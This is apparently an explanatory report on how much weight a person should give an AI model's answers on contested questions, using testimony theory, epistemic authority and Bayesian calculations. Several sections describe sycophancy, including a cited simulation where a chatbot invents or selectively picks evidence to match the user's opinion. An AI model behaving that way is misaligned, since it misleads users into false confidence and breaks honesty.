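# How Much Weight to Give an AI System's Stated View on Contested Questions

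## What the question is, and the ideas needed to answer it

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from very large collections of text and generate text in reply to questions. People use them to look up facts and to ask what is true or right on matters where informed people disagree. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe millions of users who treat the models as thought partners and guides, and ask on what basis anyone should trust the information the models give. Philosophers have worked for decades on the same question about human experts, and most of the ideas needed here come from that work.

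This report uses one example throughout. A voter's region plans a large increase in its minimum wage, and she thinks there is about a 50% chance that the increase would reduce the number of jobs there. She asks an AI model and gets the answer "probably yes, 70%", followed by several paragraphs on labour demand and studies of earlier increases. She has no way to judge this explanation. She could now raise her estimate to 70%, raise it by less, or leave it unchanged.

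A model's stated view is the answer it gives when someone asks what it thinks is true or right. The weight of that view is how much a person's confidence in a claim should change because the model asserted or denied it.

### Four kinds of contested question

A question is contested if informed people disagree about it and no accepted method has yet settled the answer. A question is checkable if somebody can confirm the answer independently of the model, now or later. A question can be both, as the voter's case shows once she breaks it into parts.

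The question of whether the region will have fewer jobs two years after the rise calls for a forecast. People dispute the answer today, but a statistics office will eventually publish the figure. It is harder to establish whether the rise caused any fall in jobs, because that depends on what would have happened in the same region without the rise, which nobody can observe. Many questions about causes, history and the effects of policies have a true answer that researchers may never establish to general satisfaction, though they can narrow the range of plausible answers. The voter's question, whether the rise would cause job losses, is one of these.

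Suppose next that the new law leaves it unclear whether delivery riders count as employees. That is a question of interpretation. A court can settle it for practical purposes, though lawyers may still think the court misread the law. Finally, whether higher pay for many workers is worth the loss of some jobs is a moral question. Two people could agree on every figure and still answer it differently. People could likewise agree on the facts and still disagree about a philosophical problem.

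### How a model comes to state a view

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In the process, the model stores a lot of information about the world in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The text about the minimum wage probably includes journal articles and government reports, as well as campaign leaflets, newspaper columns and arguments on internet forums.

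Some of what experts know is never published. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, revisit a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational-wave physics. The scientists had relied largely on tacit knowledge, built up mostly by talking within closed groups of experts. Economists could come to agree in the same way that a much-cited study is unsound, and little of that agreement would appear in the training text.

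The developer then has people grade or compare the model's answers, and trains the model further to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The philosopher P.D. Magnus notes in *On trusting chatbots* that this feedback affects tone as well as quality; OpenAI, for instance, used workers in Kenya to tag offensive passages. When answers can't be checked automatically, a second model can grade them against written criteria, a method that Marchal and colleagues also mention. On a question like the voter's, both human and model graders can reward clarity, balance and use of evidence, but they can't reliably reward correctness because nobody has established which answer is correct.

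Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, including on disputed topics, and train it to follow them. In 2025, Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, was heading "character training" at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude (Daily Nous, 2025). A business that builds a product on a model can add instructions that the user never sees. The user's wording also affects the answer, partly because models tend to shift toward what the user seems to believe, which is known as sycophancy.

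The rest is chance, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step and the software draws one. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis in philosophy, DuVall (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I want to go to the", where "zoo" might have a probability of 0.2, "park" 0.15 and "store" 0.1. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software picks "zoo" almost every time. Higher temperatures give the less likely words a better chance. A voter who asked twice might therefore get 70% the first time and 60% the second, even though nothing had changed in the model or in the world.

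### Testimony, authority and the measurement of weight

In philosophy, testimony means learning something by being told it. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes this way. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe what they are told. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that an assertion alone gives the hearer some reason to believe it, though stronger reasons can defeat that reason. Reductionists, whose view is usually traced to David Hume, hold that the hearer also needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable.

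Neither account fits a model well. Trustworthy testimony is supposed to require a competent and sincere speaker, and Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. DuVall argues that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible ordinary testifier. Marchal and colleagues set aside the dispute about belief and agree with philosophers who hold that an output can be justified if the system that produces it reliably tracks the truth. A thermometer has no beliefs either, but its reading still helps someone decide whether to take a coat. Reliability is likewise enough for the voter's purpose, since she needs to know how closely the model's answers track the facts.

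An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than a given person to find the truth in some domain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) borrows a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The source must be in a substantially better position, that position must make it able and prepared to help the person reach her goal, and she must correctly believe all this. Authority is therefore relative to a person, a domain and a time. The same model might be an authority on wages for the voter but not for a labour economist, or an authority for the voter on chemistry but not on wages. Lange thinks that some AI systems qualify but that few current ones would do so easily. The closest cases he gives are narrow medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation.

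Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives claims 70% confidence, about 70% of them are true. A single outcome can hardly test this, because about three in ten of those claims will still be false. A well-calibrated source can also be uninformative. If a wage rise reduced employment in half of all regions, a model that answered "50%" for every region would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the voter predict the effect in any particular region.

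The likelihood ratio measures what she would gain. It is the probability of the model's answer if the claim is true, divided by the probability of that answer if the claim is false. If the model would answer "probably yes" in 80 of 100 regions where a rise does cost jobs, and in 40 of 100 where it does not, the ratio is 2 and the answer is modest evidence of job losses. If it would answer "probably yes" in 80 of 100 regions either way, the ratio is 1 and the answer should not change her confidence, however well informed it sounds. Bayes' rule converts the ratio into an exact change of confidence, but finding the ratio is hard.

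### Goldman's novice, and a model in the expert's place

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described a human version of the voter's problem. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. She has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to judge between them, and she will not become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asked whether she can be justified in believing one more than the other. John Hardwig had earlier called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind. Goldman thought this too strong, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

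He also separates a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. The distinction matters for models because a model may give the voter an accurate account of the studies and of economists' disagreements about them, and still be wrong about jobs in her region.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these work less well than others when the expert is a model.

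Arguments help a novice directly only if she can assess their premises and see how these support the conclusion, and in a technical dispute she mostly cannot. Goldman suggests she can also judge indirectly. If one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections standing, that is some sign of who knows more, although he warns that speed and polish can mislead. This sign is nearly worthless with a model because, as DuVall points out, a model can always produce a reply, true or false, while a careful human expert would hold back if she had no reply she could defend. Magnus similarly argues that people who can write like physicists tend to know some physics, but that training a model on expert prose breaks this connection. The voter can still use whatever parts of the argument she can check herself.

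Goldman argues from the likelihood ratio that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind followers would repeat whatever he believed, so a thousand of them add nothing to his word. A model trained on economists' writings is partly in the same position. DuVall counts a model's usual agreement with the consensus in a field in its favour, but training on that consensus would produce the agreement whether or not the consensus was right. Magnus thinks that asking again, or asking a second chatbot, leaves the user little better off. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, the voter would want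 to know how far two models' errors overlap before counting them as two opinions, and she has no easy way to find out.

People appraise human experts by their degrees, licences and reputation among colleagues. Specialists can likewise grade a model's answers, and DuVall accepts that this meets the criterion. He admits, though, that the criterion is easy to meet, since a man who took all his opinions from a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, would meet it if the answers happened to be right. Developers also alter their models between conversations, so an old appraisal may not apply to the current system. The minimum wage presents a plainer difficulty because the qualified appraisers disagree about the answer.

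Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The company behind a model has commercial interests, and DuVall argues that biases in human-written training text make an unbiased model impossible. The voter can learn which company made the model but usually cannot read all the instructions that shaped the answer, so she has less to go on than with an economist whose employer and funding she could look up.

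Track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, also carries over best to AI systems. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in the street that day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must have some special way of knowing, and a novice can establish this without sharing that knowledge. Models are unusually easy to test this way because an examiner can quickly give a model thousands of questions with known answers.

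The voter, however, can't check the model's answer as she could check an eclipse prediction, because nobody will observe her region without the wage rise. She has to rely on the model's record on other questions and assume that it carries over. This is the problem of transfer. Magnus argues that the assumption is reasonable with a human source, because it would be a coincidence if the source's reliability ended just where one's own knowledge did. He found that it could fail with the ChatGPT of 2023, which could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then badly about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. One example from an early system proves little about present ones, but it does show that transfer needs evidence of its own.

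### Four positions

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, distinguishes between deciding whom to believe by assessing the issue oneself and doing so by assessing the reliability of the people who testify. Three of the four positions on the voter's case rely at least partly on judging the source.

- On the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace the voter's own reasons, so if the model is an authority for her on wages and jobs, she should adopt its 70%.
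- On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is a strong reason, which she should combine with whatever other reasons she has.
- A stricter view gives weight only to reasons she can assess, so a bare verdict, or one that rests on studies she cannot judge, should leave her where she was.
- The remaining view permits her to trust the model on a question that nobody can check, provided that its reasoning has held up under testing on questions that people can.

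## The case for deferring to a more reliable system

Defenders of preemption argue that the voter should drop her own reasons and adopt the model's 70%, because someone who mixes a better judge's answers with her own will usually end up with worse answers than the judge's. Most people already treat a good doctor's diagnosis in much the same way, so the advice is less extreme than it sounds.

### From commands to beliefs

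The idea comes from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, who asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's, a problem he returns to in *The Problem of Authority*. His answer, the "service conception", is that a legitimate authority helps people act on reasons they already have. Suppose two neighbours take a boundary dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and rules. If the neighbours weighed the ruling as just one more consideration, they would lose the benefit of having an arbitrator. The ruling gives them what Raz calls a preemptive reason, which reflects and replaces their earlier reasons.

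Raz also proposed that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following the first person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) quotes a later passage in which Raz extends this to expert advice. Raz writes that a person benefits from the advice only if she lets it preempt her own assessment of the evidence.

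Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to beliefs in a 2012 book, which she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She starts from self-trust. People can't check their own faculties without using them, so they have to trust those faculties to some extent. Consistency requires a person to trust other people whose faculties resemble hers, and to trust some of them more than herself. A person may treat someone else as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the other person believes than by working it out herself. The authority's belief gives her a preemptive reason to believe the same thing, as the arbitrator's ruling gives the neighbours a preemptive reason to act.

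Other philosophers who accept epistemic authority doubt that it works like the authority Raz describes. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), agrees that authorities give preemptive reasons but thinks Zagzebski overlooks important differences between authority over action and authority over belief. McMyler points out that an authority in Raz's sense exercises a power by doing something, such as giving an order, whereas holding a belief is not an act directed at anyone. The voter does not need to settle this dispute, because the main argument for deferring depends only on how often each party is right.

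### The track-record argument

When he endorses an authority's judgement, Raz writes, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Suppose that the voter is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and that a system is right on 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that her mistake on a question makes a mistake by the system no more or less likely. Over 400 questions, the average result would be:

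| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter right | 221 | 39 | 260 |
| Voter wrong | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The two disagree on 158 questions, and the system is right on 119 of them, or about 75%. If the voter always defers, she gets 340 right, or 85%. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she gets the 221 on which both are right plus half of the 158, for a total of 300, or 75%. This is better than the 65% she gets on her own, but it is 40 fewer correct answers than she gets by always deferring.

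Overriding the system helps only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose she has first-hand knowledge in 20 of the 158 disagreements. If she is right in 14 of those 20, overriding the system there raises her total from 340 to 348. If she is right in only 8, her total falls to 336. Picking the right cases is hard because she is right in 39 disagreements and wrong in 119, so whatever she uses to pick them must be more than three times as common in the disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. A strong feeling of certainty may well fail that test, since people also feel certain about many of their mistakes.

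The system would be right in most of its disagreements with the voter even if their errors were not independent. If the voter made every mistake the system made, as well as others of her own, the system would be right in all their disagreements. If they never made a mistake on the same question, it would still be right in 70% of them. The size of the gap in reliability matters more than whether the errors are independent. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, writes that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

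### Should her own reasons count for nothing?

These figures support adopting the system's verdict, but preemption also requires the voter to set aside her own reasons, even when they support that verdict. In the table, she and the system agree on 242 questions and are right on 221 of them (about 91%). If she ignored her own view, she would be 85% confident in every answer, when she could be 91% confident where they agree and 75% confident where they disagree. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's more general argument that a verdict and a further independent reason together support a claim better than the verdict alone.

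Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption in a paper also titled *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually also gets a reason to think that the belief comes from a better evaluation of her own evidence. That reason is an "undercutting defeater", meaning that it stops her evidence from supporting a conclusion without itself supporting the opposite one. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer judge their colour by how they look, and looking again will not help.

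Grundmann argues that if a layperson combines an expert's verdict with evidence the expert has already considered, her final confidence will differ at least slightly from the expert's. Any such difference is probably irrational, he argues, because she has counted some evidence twice or weighed it less skilfully. He imagines a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, there is not always a fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and took it into account.

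The argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a limited form of preemption, under which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

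The condition about shared evidence explains the 91%. If the errors are independent, the system hasn't already accounted for what led the voter to her view, so her agreement is new information. If the system had already weighed everything she knew, its confidence would reflect her evidence and her agreement would add nothing. The vast amount of text a model is trained on probably includes any published argument about the minimum wage that she has come across, but it won't include last week's announcement by the largest employer in her town that it would close if the increase went ahead.

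### Artificial authorities

Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs, which would exclude an AI model. The philosopher Rico Hauswald proposes a functional definition instead. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald's definition treats anything as an epistemic authority if it gives indications of truth strong enough that a person should adopt the belief they suggest. Bell objects that this reduces authority to reliability, since it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the claim that highly accurate AI systems have genuine epistemic expertise.

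The voter could accept both objections and still have reason to defer, since reliability is enough for her purpose.

Lange calls preemption by such systems AI Preemptionism. He rejects it in favour of a total evidence view, but he sees its appeal in narrow domains, where some systems are free of fatigue and human cognitive biases, can improve faster than a human expert, and work without social or economic pressure. The last advantage hardly applies to a commercial chatbot. Lange also notes that language models have biases of their own. For example, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can affect which one a model picks.

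### Uncritical deference

Authorities can overlook things that a layperson knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly one leg of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński followed him, although his own reasons seem to have been good and the instructor may not have known them.

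Constantin and Grundmann reply that a question is no longer in the authority's domain once the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and check. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose her authority on the question even when people looked up and saw the comet. The simpler reply is that Grundmann already exempts evidence that a layperson has reason to think the expert lacks.

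Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI. Users cannot see how a system reaches its outputs, so its past successes may lead them to think it infallible and to assume that it has already considered their reasons. Unlike Bocheński, the voter can type in the news about the employer and ask again. Lange recommends doing this, but sycophancy makes the new answer harder to interpret. If it moves to 80%, the change may reflect the new fact or what she seemed to expect. She can reduce the risk of sycophancy by starting a new conversation and stating the fact without saying what she makes of it.

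### Entrenchment in a corrupt community

Jennifer Lackey objects that people may trust the wrong authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are more likely than she is to be right. If their word replaces her own reasons, she loses the means of finding out that they are wrong. Jäger answers that this counts only against theories that treat anyone she believes to be an authority as one. If an authority must actually be in a better position to find the truth, the leaders do not qualify. He concedes that this does not help people choose the right authorities.

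Grundmann holds that an authority's verdict replaces only a person's reasons within the authority's field, so she can still doubt the authority because of disagreement among experts, logical mistakes or conflicts with other disciplines. Jäger doubts that such outside evidence will always be available in a thoroughly corrupt community. Grundmann does not think a person may reject a verdict merely because it seems absurd. Zagzebski thinks that a patient whose doctor prescribes thousands of pills may withdraw her trust because the advice is outrageous. Grundmann objects that this brings back the reasons the doctor's verdict replaced, and that some true expert claims also sound absurd to laypeople.

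Lange argues that AI makes entrenchment worse because algorithms can shape what people see without their noticing. He adds that AI authorities lack clear "epistemic failure markers", the signs by which people notice that a source has gone wrong. People can notice when a human expert makes an incoherent claim, reasons badly or breaks with the field's methods. Lange thinks AI authorities show no hesitation or self-doubt and no reasoning that a user can follow.

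This description is wrong for current chatbots. It is a much better fit for an imaging system that returns only a label. The voter's answer came with a "probably", a figure of 70% and several paragraphs of explanation, and many models now also display intermediate reasoning. If the text contains a contradiction, an arithmetic error or a reference to a study that does not exist, she could discover it without knowing much economics.

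Still, the likelihood ratio matters here too, because a hedge signals a possible error only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Training could make it equally common in both, since the people who grade answers may prefer a modest tone whether or not the question is doubtful. Displayed reasoning has a similar weakness, because the steps a model writes out need not be the ones that produced its answer. Lange gives no measurements on either point. A narrower version of his claim is more plausible: models give many signs of doubt, but users cannot assume those signs indicate mistakes.

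The voter can also look for signs of failure herself. She could ask the model the same question in several new conversations, reverse the order of the options, or ask for the best case on the other side and see whether the answer changes. Few human experts would tolerate being tested this way. If the answer changes with the order of the options, as Lange says can happen, she has found the kind of warning that he thinks AI lacks. A stable answer is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

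### Losing one's own grounds

The remaining objection is that preemption can stop people from basing a belief on their own good reasons. Zagzebski does not ask people to ignore their reasons, so Jäger takes her to mean that they should stop basing the belief on them. He argues that this looks like a step backwards if those reasons were good. It may not even be psychologically possible to keep a reason in mind, think it good, and not use it.

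Lange argues that people who share a human expert's framework can partly reconstruct the expert's reasoning, but many AI systems return only a result. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system may not know which features of the case counted most. If she also stops using her own medical reasoning, she has no medical grounds for the diagnosis.

Grundmann would reply that a person keeps the replaced reasons but should not use them on this question. The doctor keeps her training, and the patient is better off with the more accurate diagnosis. But she understands the case less well and may lose the skill she would need to notice when the system fails, so the objection is right that deferring has a drawback, even if it makes her more accurate today. The voter has much less to lose, because she has very little basis for her 50%. Jäger, who rejects preemption as a general rule, accepts that it may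 be appropriate when a person is completely clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable.

### The success rate the argument needs

The voter is close to clueless, but she does not know that the model is highly reliable on her question. In the worked example, the system was right on 85% of questions of the kind she was asking, but published scores often combine several kinds. Suppose a model scores 85% on a test in which three-quarters of the questions have settled textbook answers and the rest are forecasts about jobs after a wage rise. It could do so by getting 95% of the textbook questions and 55% of the forecasts right. A voter who was right on 65% of such forecasts would become less accurate on them by deferring.

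She therefore needs the model's record on forecasts of this kind, especially how often its 70% answers turn out to be right. It is much harder to compile such a record for her actual question, whether the rise would cause job losses.

Grundmann's conditions are also harder to meet on a contested question. Economists disagree about the minimum wage, and preemption still allows a user to consider outside reasons such as disagreement among experts. That disagreement also gives her some reason to suspect that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. A defender of preemption could reply that she should still defer to a model that had proved more accurate than the economists. That would be a good reply if the model's record came from predicting the effects of wage rises, but success in economics exams would not be enough.

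## The case for treating the answer as one piece of evidence

A model can be informative even if it is far from an authority. On the total evidence view, the voter keeps her own reasons and adds the model's answer to them, giving it as much weight as the model's reliability on such questions justifies. Lange defends this view for AI systems.

### When to stop deferring

Lange turns the view into a rule. A user should defer by default to a system that qualifies as an authority, but should withhold or revisit that deference in any of four cases:

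- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- The system shows signs of systematic bias, or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the employer's announcement in the voter's town.

Lange expects this rule to keep doctors and lawyers in practice, because they have to watch for the exceptions. He also thinks it justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone and explains why distrust of an unproven system can be reasonable. The claim about practice is doubtful. A radiologist who accepts the default in 95 scans out of 100 gets little practice reading scans, and Lange gives no evidence that watching for exceptions preserves the skill.

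If none of the four cases applies, the user defers, so Lange's rule comes close to the limited preemption that Grundmann defends. On a contested question, at least one case nearly always applies, because informed people disagree about the answer. The rule then requires the voter to withhold or revisit her deference, but doesn't specify what her estimate should be. If she ignored the answer, she might lose good evidence, since a model that nobody has validated on wage rises may still be right about them more often than chance.

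### Disagreeing with a model

Philosophers have long debated what a person should do on learning that someone equally capable, with the same evidence, has reached a different conclusion. Suppose two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from the same stand and name different winners. On conciliatory views, each should become less confident. Adam Elga's equal weight view requires each to give the other's judgement the same weight as their own, which philosophers often take to mean moving their confidence halfway towards the other's. On steadfast views, such as Thomas Kelly's, each may keep their original opinion. Some defenders of these views argue that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, so disagreement need not be a sign of a mistake.

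If the voter gave the model's view the same weight as her own, she would go from 50% to 60%. But the equal weight view is about peers, and she has no reason to think the model is her peer. It has learned from far more writing about wages than she will ever read, but it has no information about her town's largest employer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that the concept of a peer fits AI systems at all, because philosophers define peers partly by traits that hardly apply to such systems, such as intelligence and freedom from bias.

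Even among people, it can be unclear who is relying on the same evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn et al., 2016) gives the example of two chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot explain how. One is 70% confident that a particular chick is male and the other is 90% confident, but they may be responding to different cues. The voter has the same problem with the model, because nobody can tell her exactly which parts of the training text led to its 70%.

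Steadfast views better suit users who have already weighed much of the evidence. A labour economist who has spent years weighing the studies may learn little from a model that learned from summaries of them. The voter's 50% reflects hardly any evidence, so she has little reason to hold to it when the model disagrees.

Pozzi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A hypothetical AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for similar patients. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who has had bad experiences with these drugs. Other writers have proposed deferring to the system, overruling it or asking a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues think each response is sometimes right but none works as a general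 rule. The total evidence view can explain why. The system draws on many past patients and the doctor has information about this one, so the better answer depends on how much each adds. Pozzi and colleagues also note that accuracy is easier to define for a diagnosis than for a recommended treatment. The calculations below likewise apply to claims that are true or false, such as whether the wage rise would cost jobs.

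### The weight of a single answer

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The voter takes account of an answer by multiplying her odds by the answer's likelihood ratio.

Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly with probability *r*, whether the right answer is yes or no. A "yes" then has probability *r* if the claim is true and 1 − *r* if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.8, the ratio is 4, and a "yes" takes the voter from 50% to 80%. The same answer would take someone from 30% to 63%, and someone else from 10% to 31%. These people give the model the same weight and still disagree afterwards because they had different reasons to begin with.

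She should weigh the model's answer by its accuracy on questions like hers. The model imagined earlier scored 85% on a mixed test but only 55% on forecasts about jobs. Its likelihood ratio on a jobs forecast is therefore about 1.2, and a "yes" should raise her estimate from 50% to 55%.

The same method works for the earlier example, in which the voter was right on 65% of questions and the system on 85%. Their ratios are 1.86 and 5.67. Multiplying these gives the 91% found where the two agree, and dividing the larger by the smaller gives the 75% where they disagree. She sides with the system either way, as she would if she deferred, but her confidence differs, which matters if she will act only above some threshold. If she would oppose the wage rise only when at least 80% sure of job losses, she would oppose it when she and the system both predicted them, but not when the system alone did.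 If she deferred, she would be 85% sure in both cases.

Some models are more reliable when they answer "no" than when they answer "yes", or the reverse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, all three overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, so a "no" from a model with this bias deserves more weight than a "yes". So does a "no" from the model in the first likelihood-ratio example, which answered "yes" in 80% of regions with job losses and 40% of those without. Its "yes" would raise the voter's estimate from 50% to 67%, while its "no", with a ratio of one third, would lower it from 50% to 25%.

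### Why disagreement can tell her more than agreement

Suppose the voter had asked, "Won't this wage rise cost us jobs?" The model might say yes because its training has made it likely to go along with the view a question implies. Let *s* be the probability that something other than the truth fixes the answer, and let *q* be the probability that this other factor favours the user's side. The rest of the time, the model is right with probability *r*, as before. The chance that it agrees with her is then:

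- (1 − *s*)*r* + *sq* if her side is right
- (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *sq* if her side is wrong

With *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, the chance of agreement is 0.85 if her side is right and 0.55 if it is wrong. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which raises her confidence from 50% to only about 61%. The chance of disagreement is 0.15 if her side is right and 0.45 if it is wrong, so disagreement has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers her confidence from 50% to 25%.

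In 100 such conversations, half of them about true claims, the model would agree with the user in 70, and in 45 of those it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. It would disagree in 30, and the other factor would have produced only 5 of those disagreements. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, while most of the disagreement comes from whatever ability the model has to get the answer right.

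The disagreement is still no better evidence than it would be from an impartial model of the same accuracy, which would lower her confidence from 50% to 20%. A tendency to agree weakens agreement as evidence but leaves disagreement nearly as strong as before. The table shows the results for other values, keeping *r* = 0.8 and a starting confidence of 50%.

| What fixes the answer | Her confidence if the model agrees | If it disagrees |
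|---|---|---|
| Only the model's ability to find the truth (*s* = 0) | 80% | 20% |
| Another factor half the time, favouring neither side (*q* = 0.5) | 65% | 35% |
| Another factor half the time, usually on her side (*q* = 0.9) | 61% | 25% |
| Another factor half the time, always on her side (*q* = 1) | 60% | 20% |
| Another factor 80% of the time, usually on her side (*q* = 0.9) | 54% | 33% |
| Another factor half the time, usually against her side (*q* = 0.1) | 75% | 39% |

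The last row reverses the asymmetry. A developer's rules might make a model less likely to endorse strong claims about a disputed policy. If the voter had made such a claim, the model's agreement would then be stronger evidence than its disagreement. So she needs some idea of which answer the other factor makes more likely. Better still, she can reduce the chance that it affects the answer at all. If neutral wording brought *s* down to zero, a "yes" would take her to 80% and a "no" to 20%, and she would not need to correct for a bias whose size she can only guess.

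An *s* of 0.5 is plausible for some current models. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite measurements that put a similar quantity at 50% to 70%. They simulated long conversations in which a user states an opinion, a chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. Some replies were impartial. In others, the chatbot chose or invented whatever evidence would best support the opinion the user had just stated. The user began at 50% and assumed every reply was impartial.

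Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% confident of something false. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly finds that if a system picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

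The same mistake is possible on a small scale. Suppose the voter asks the model her leading question in ten different ways and gets ten agreeable answers. If she counted each as new evidence with a ratio of 1.5, she would end up almost 99% confident. If the same tendency or underlying judgement produced all ten answers, she should still be 61% confident.

When a human colleague gives way after hearing an argument, that is usually some evidence that the argument is good. A model that gives way whenever a user pushes back provides no such evidence. Suppose a model backs down in 90% of the cases where it was right and 95% of the cases where it was wrong. The ratio of those rates is close to 1, so its backing down is almost no evidence about whether it was right. It stands firm twice as often when it is right (10% of cases, compared with 5%), so if it does stand firm, the voter should double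 the odds that it is right.

### When to adopt the model's number

The model's answer to the voter was 70%, rather than just "yes." She could adopt that figure, average it with her own, or combine the two as separate pieces of evidence.

Strictly, she should ask how likely the model was to output "70%" if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. Hardly anyone has such detailed expectations. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that a person preparing for two advisers, each giving probabilities for two claims in steps of 10%, would need to consider more than 300,000 possibilities. They propose a shortcut called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others".

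To derive it, they suppose that an adviser reports a probability to the nearest tenth and is more likely to report high figures if the claim is true. In the simplest version, the chance of each report is proportional to the figure itself. If the claim is true, the chance of hearing "70%" is 7 in 55, because the numbers from 0 to 10 add up to 55. If it is false, the chance is 3 in 55. The ratio is 7/3, which is just the adviser's own odds. So each person multiplies her odds by the other's, and probabilities of *p* and *q* (here the adviser's figure) combine to give:

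*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

| Voter's own figure | Model's figure | Adopt the model's | Average | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 78% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |

In the voter's case, Upco gives the same answer as adopting the model's figure. Her 50% reflects no evidence either way, so Upco leaves the model's 70% unchanged. Averaging would put her at 60%, which treats her lack of an opinion as a reason to think the chances are even.

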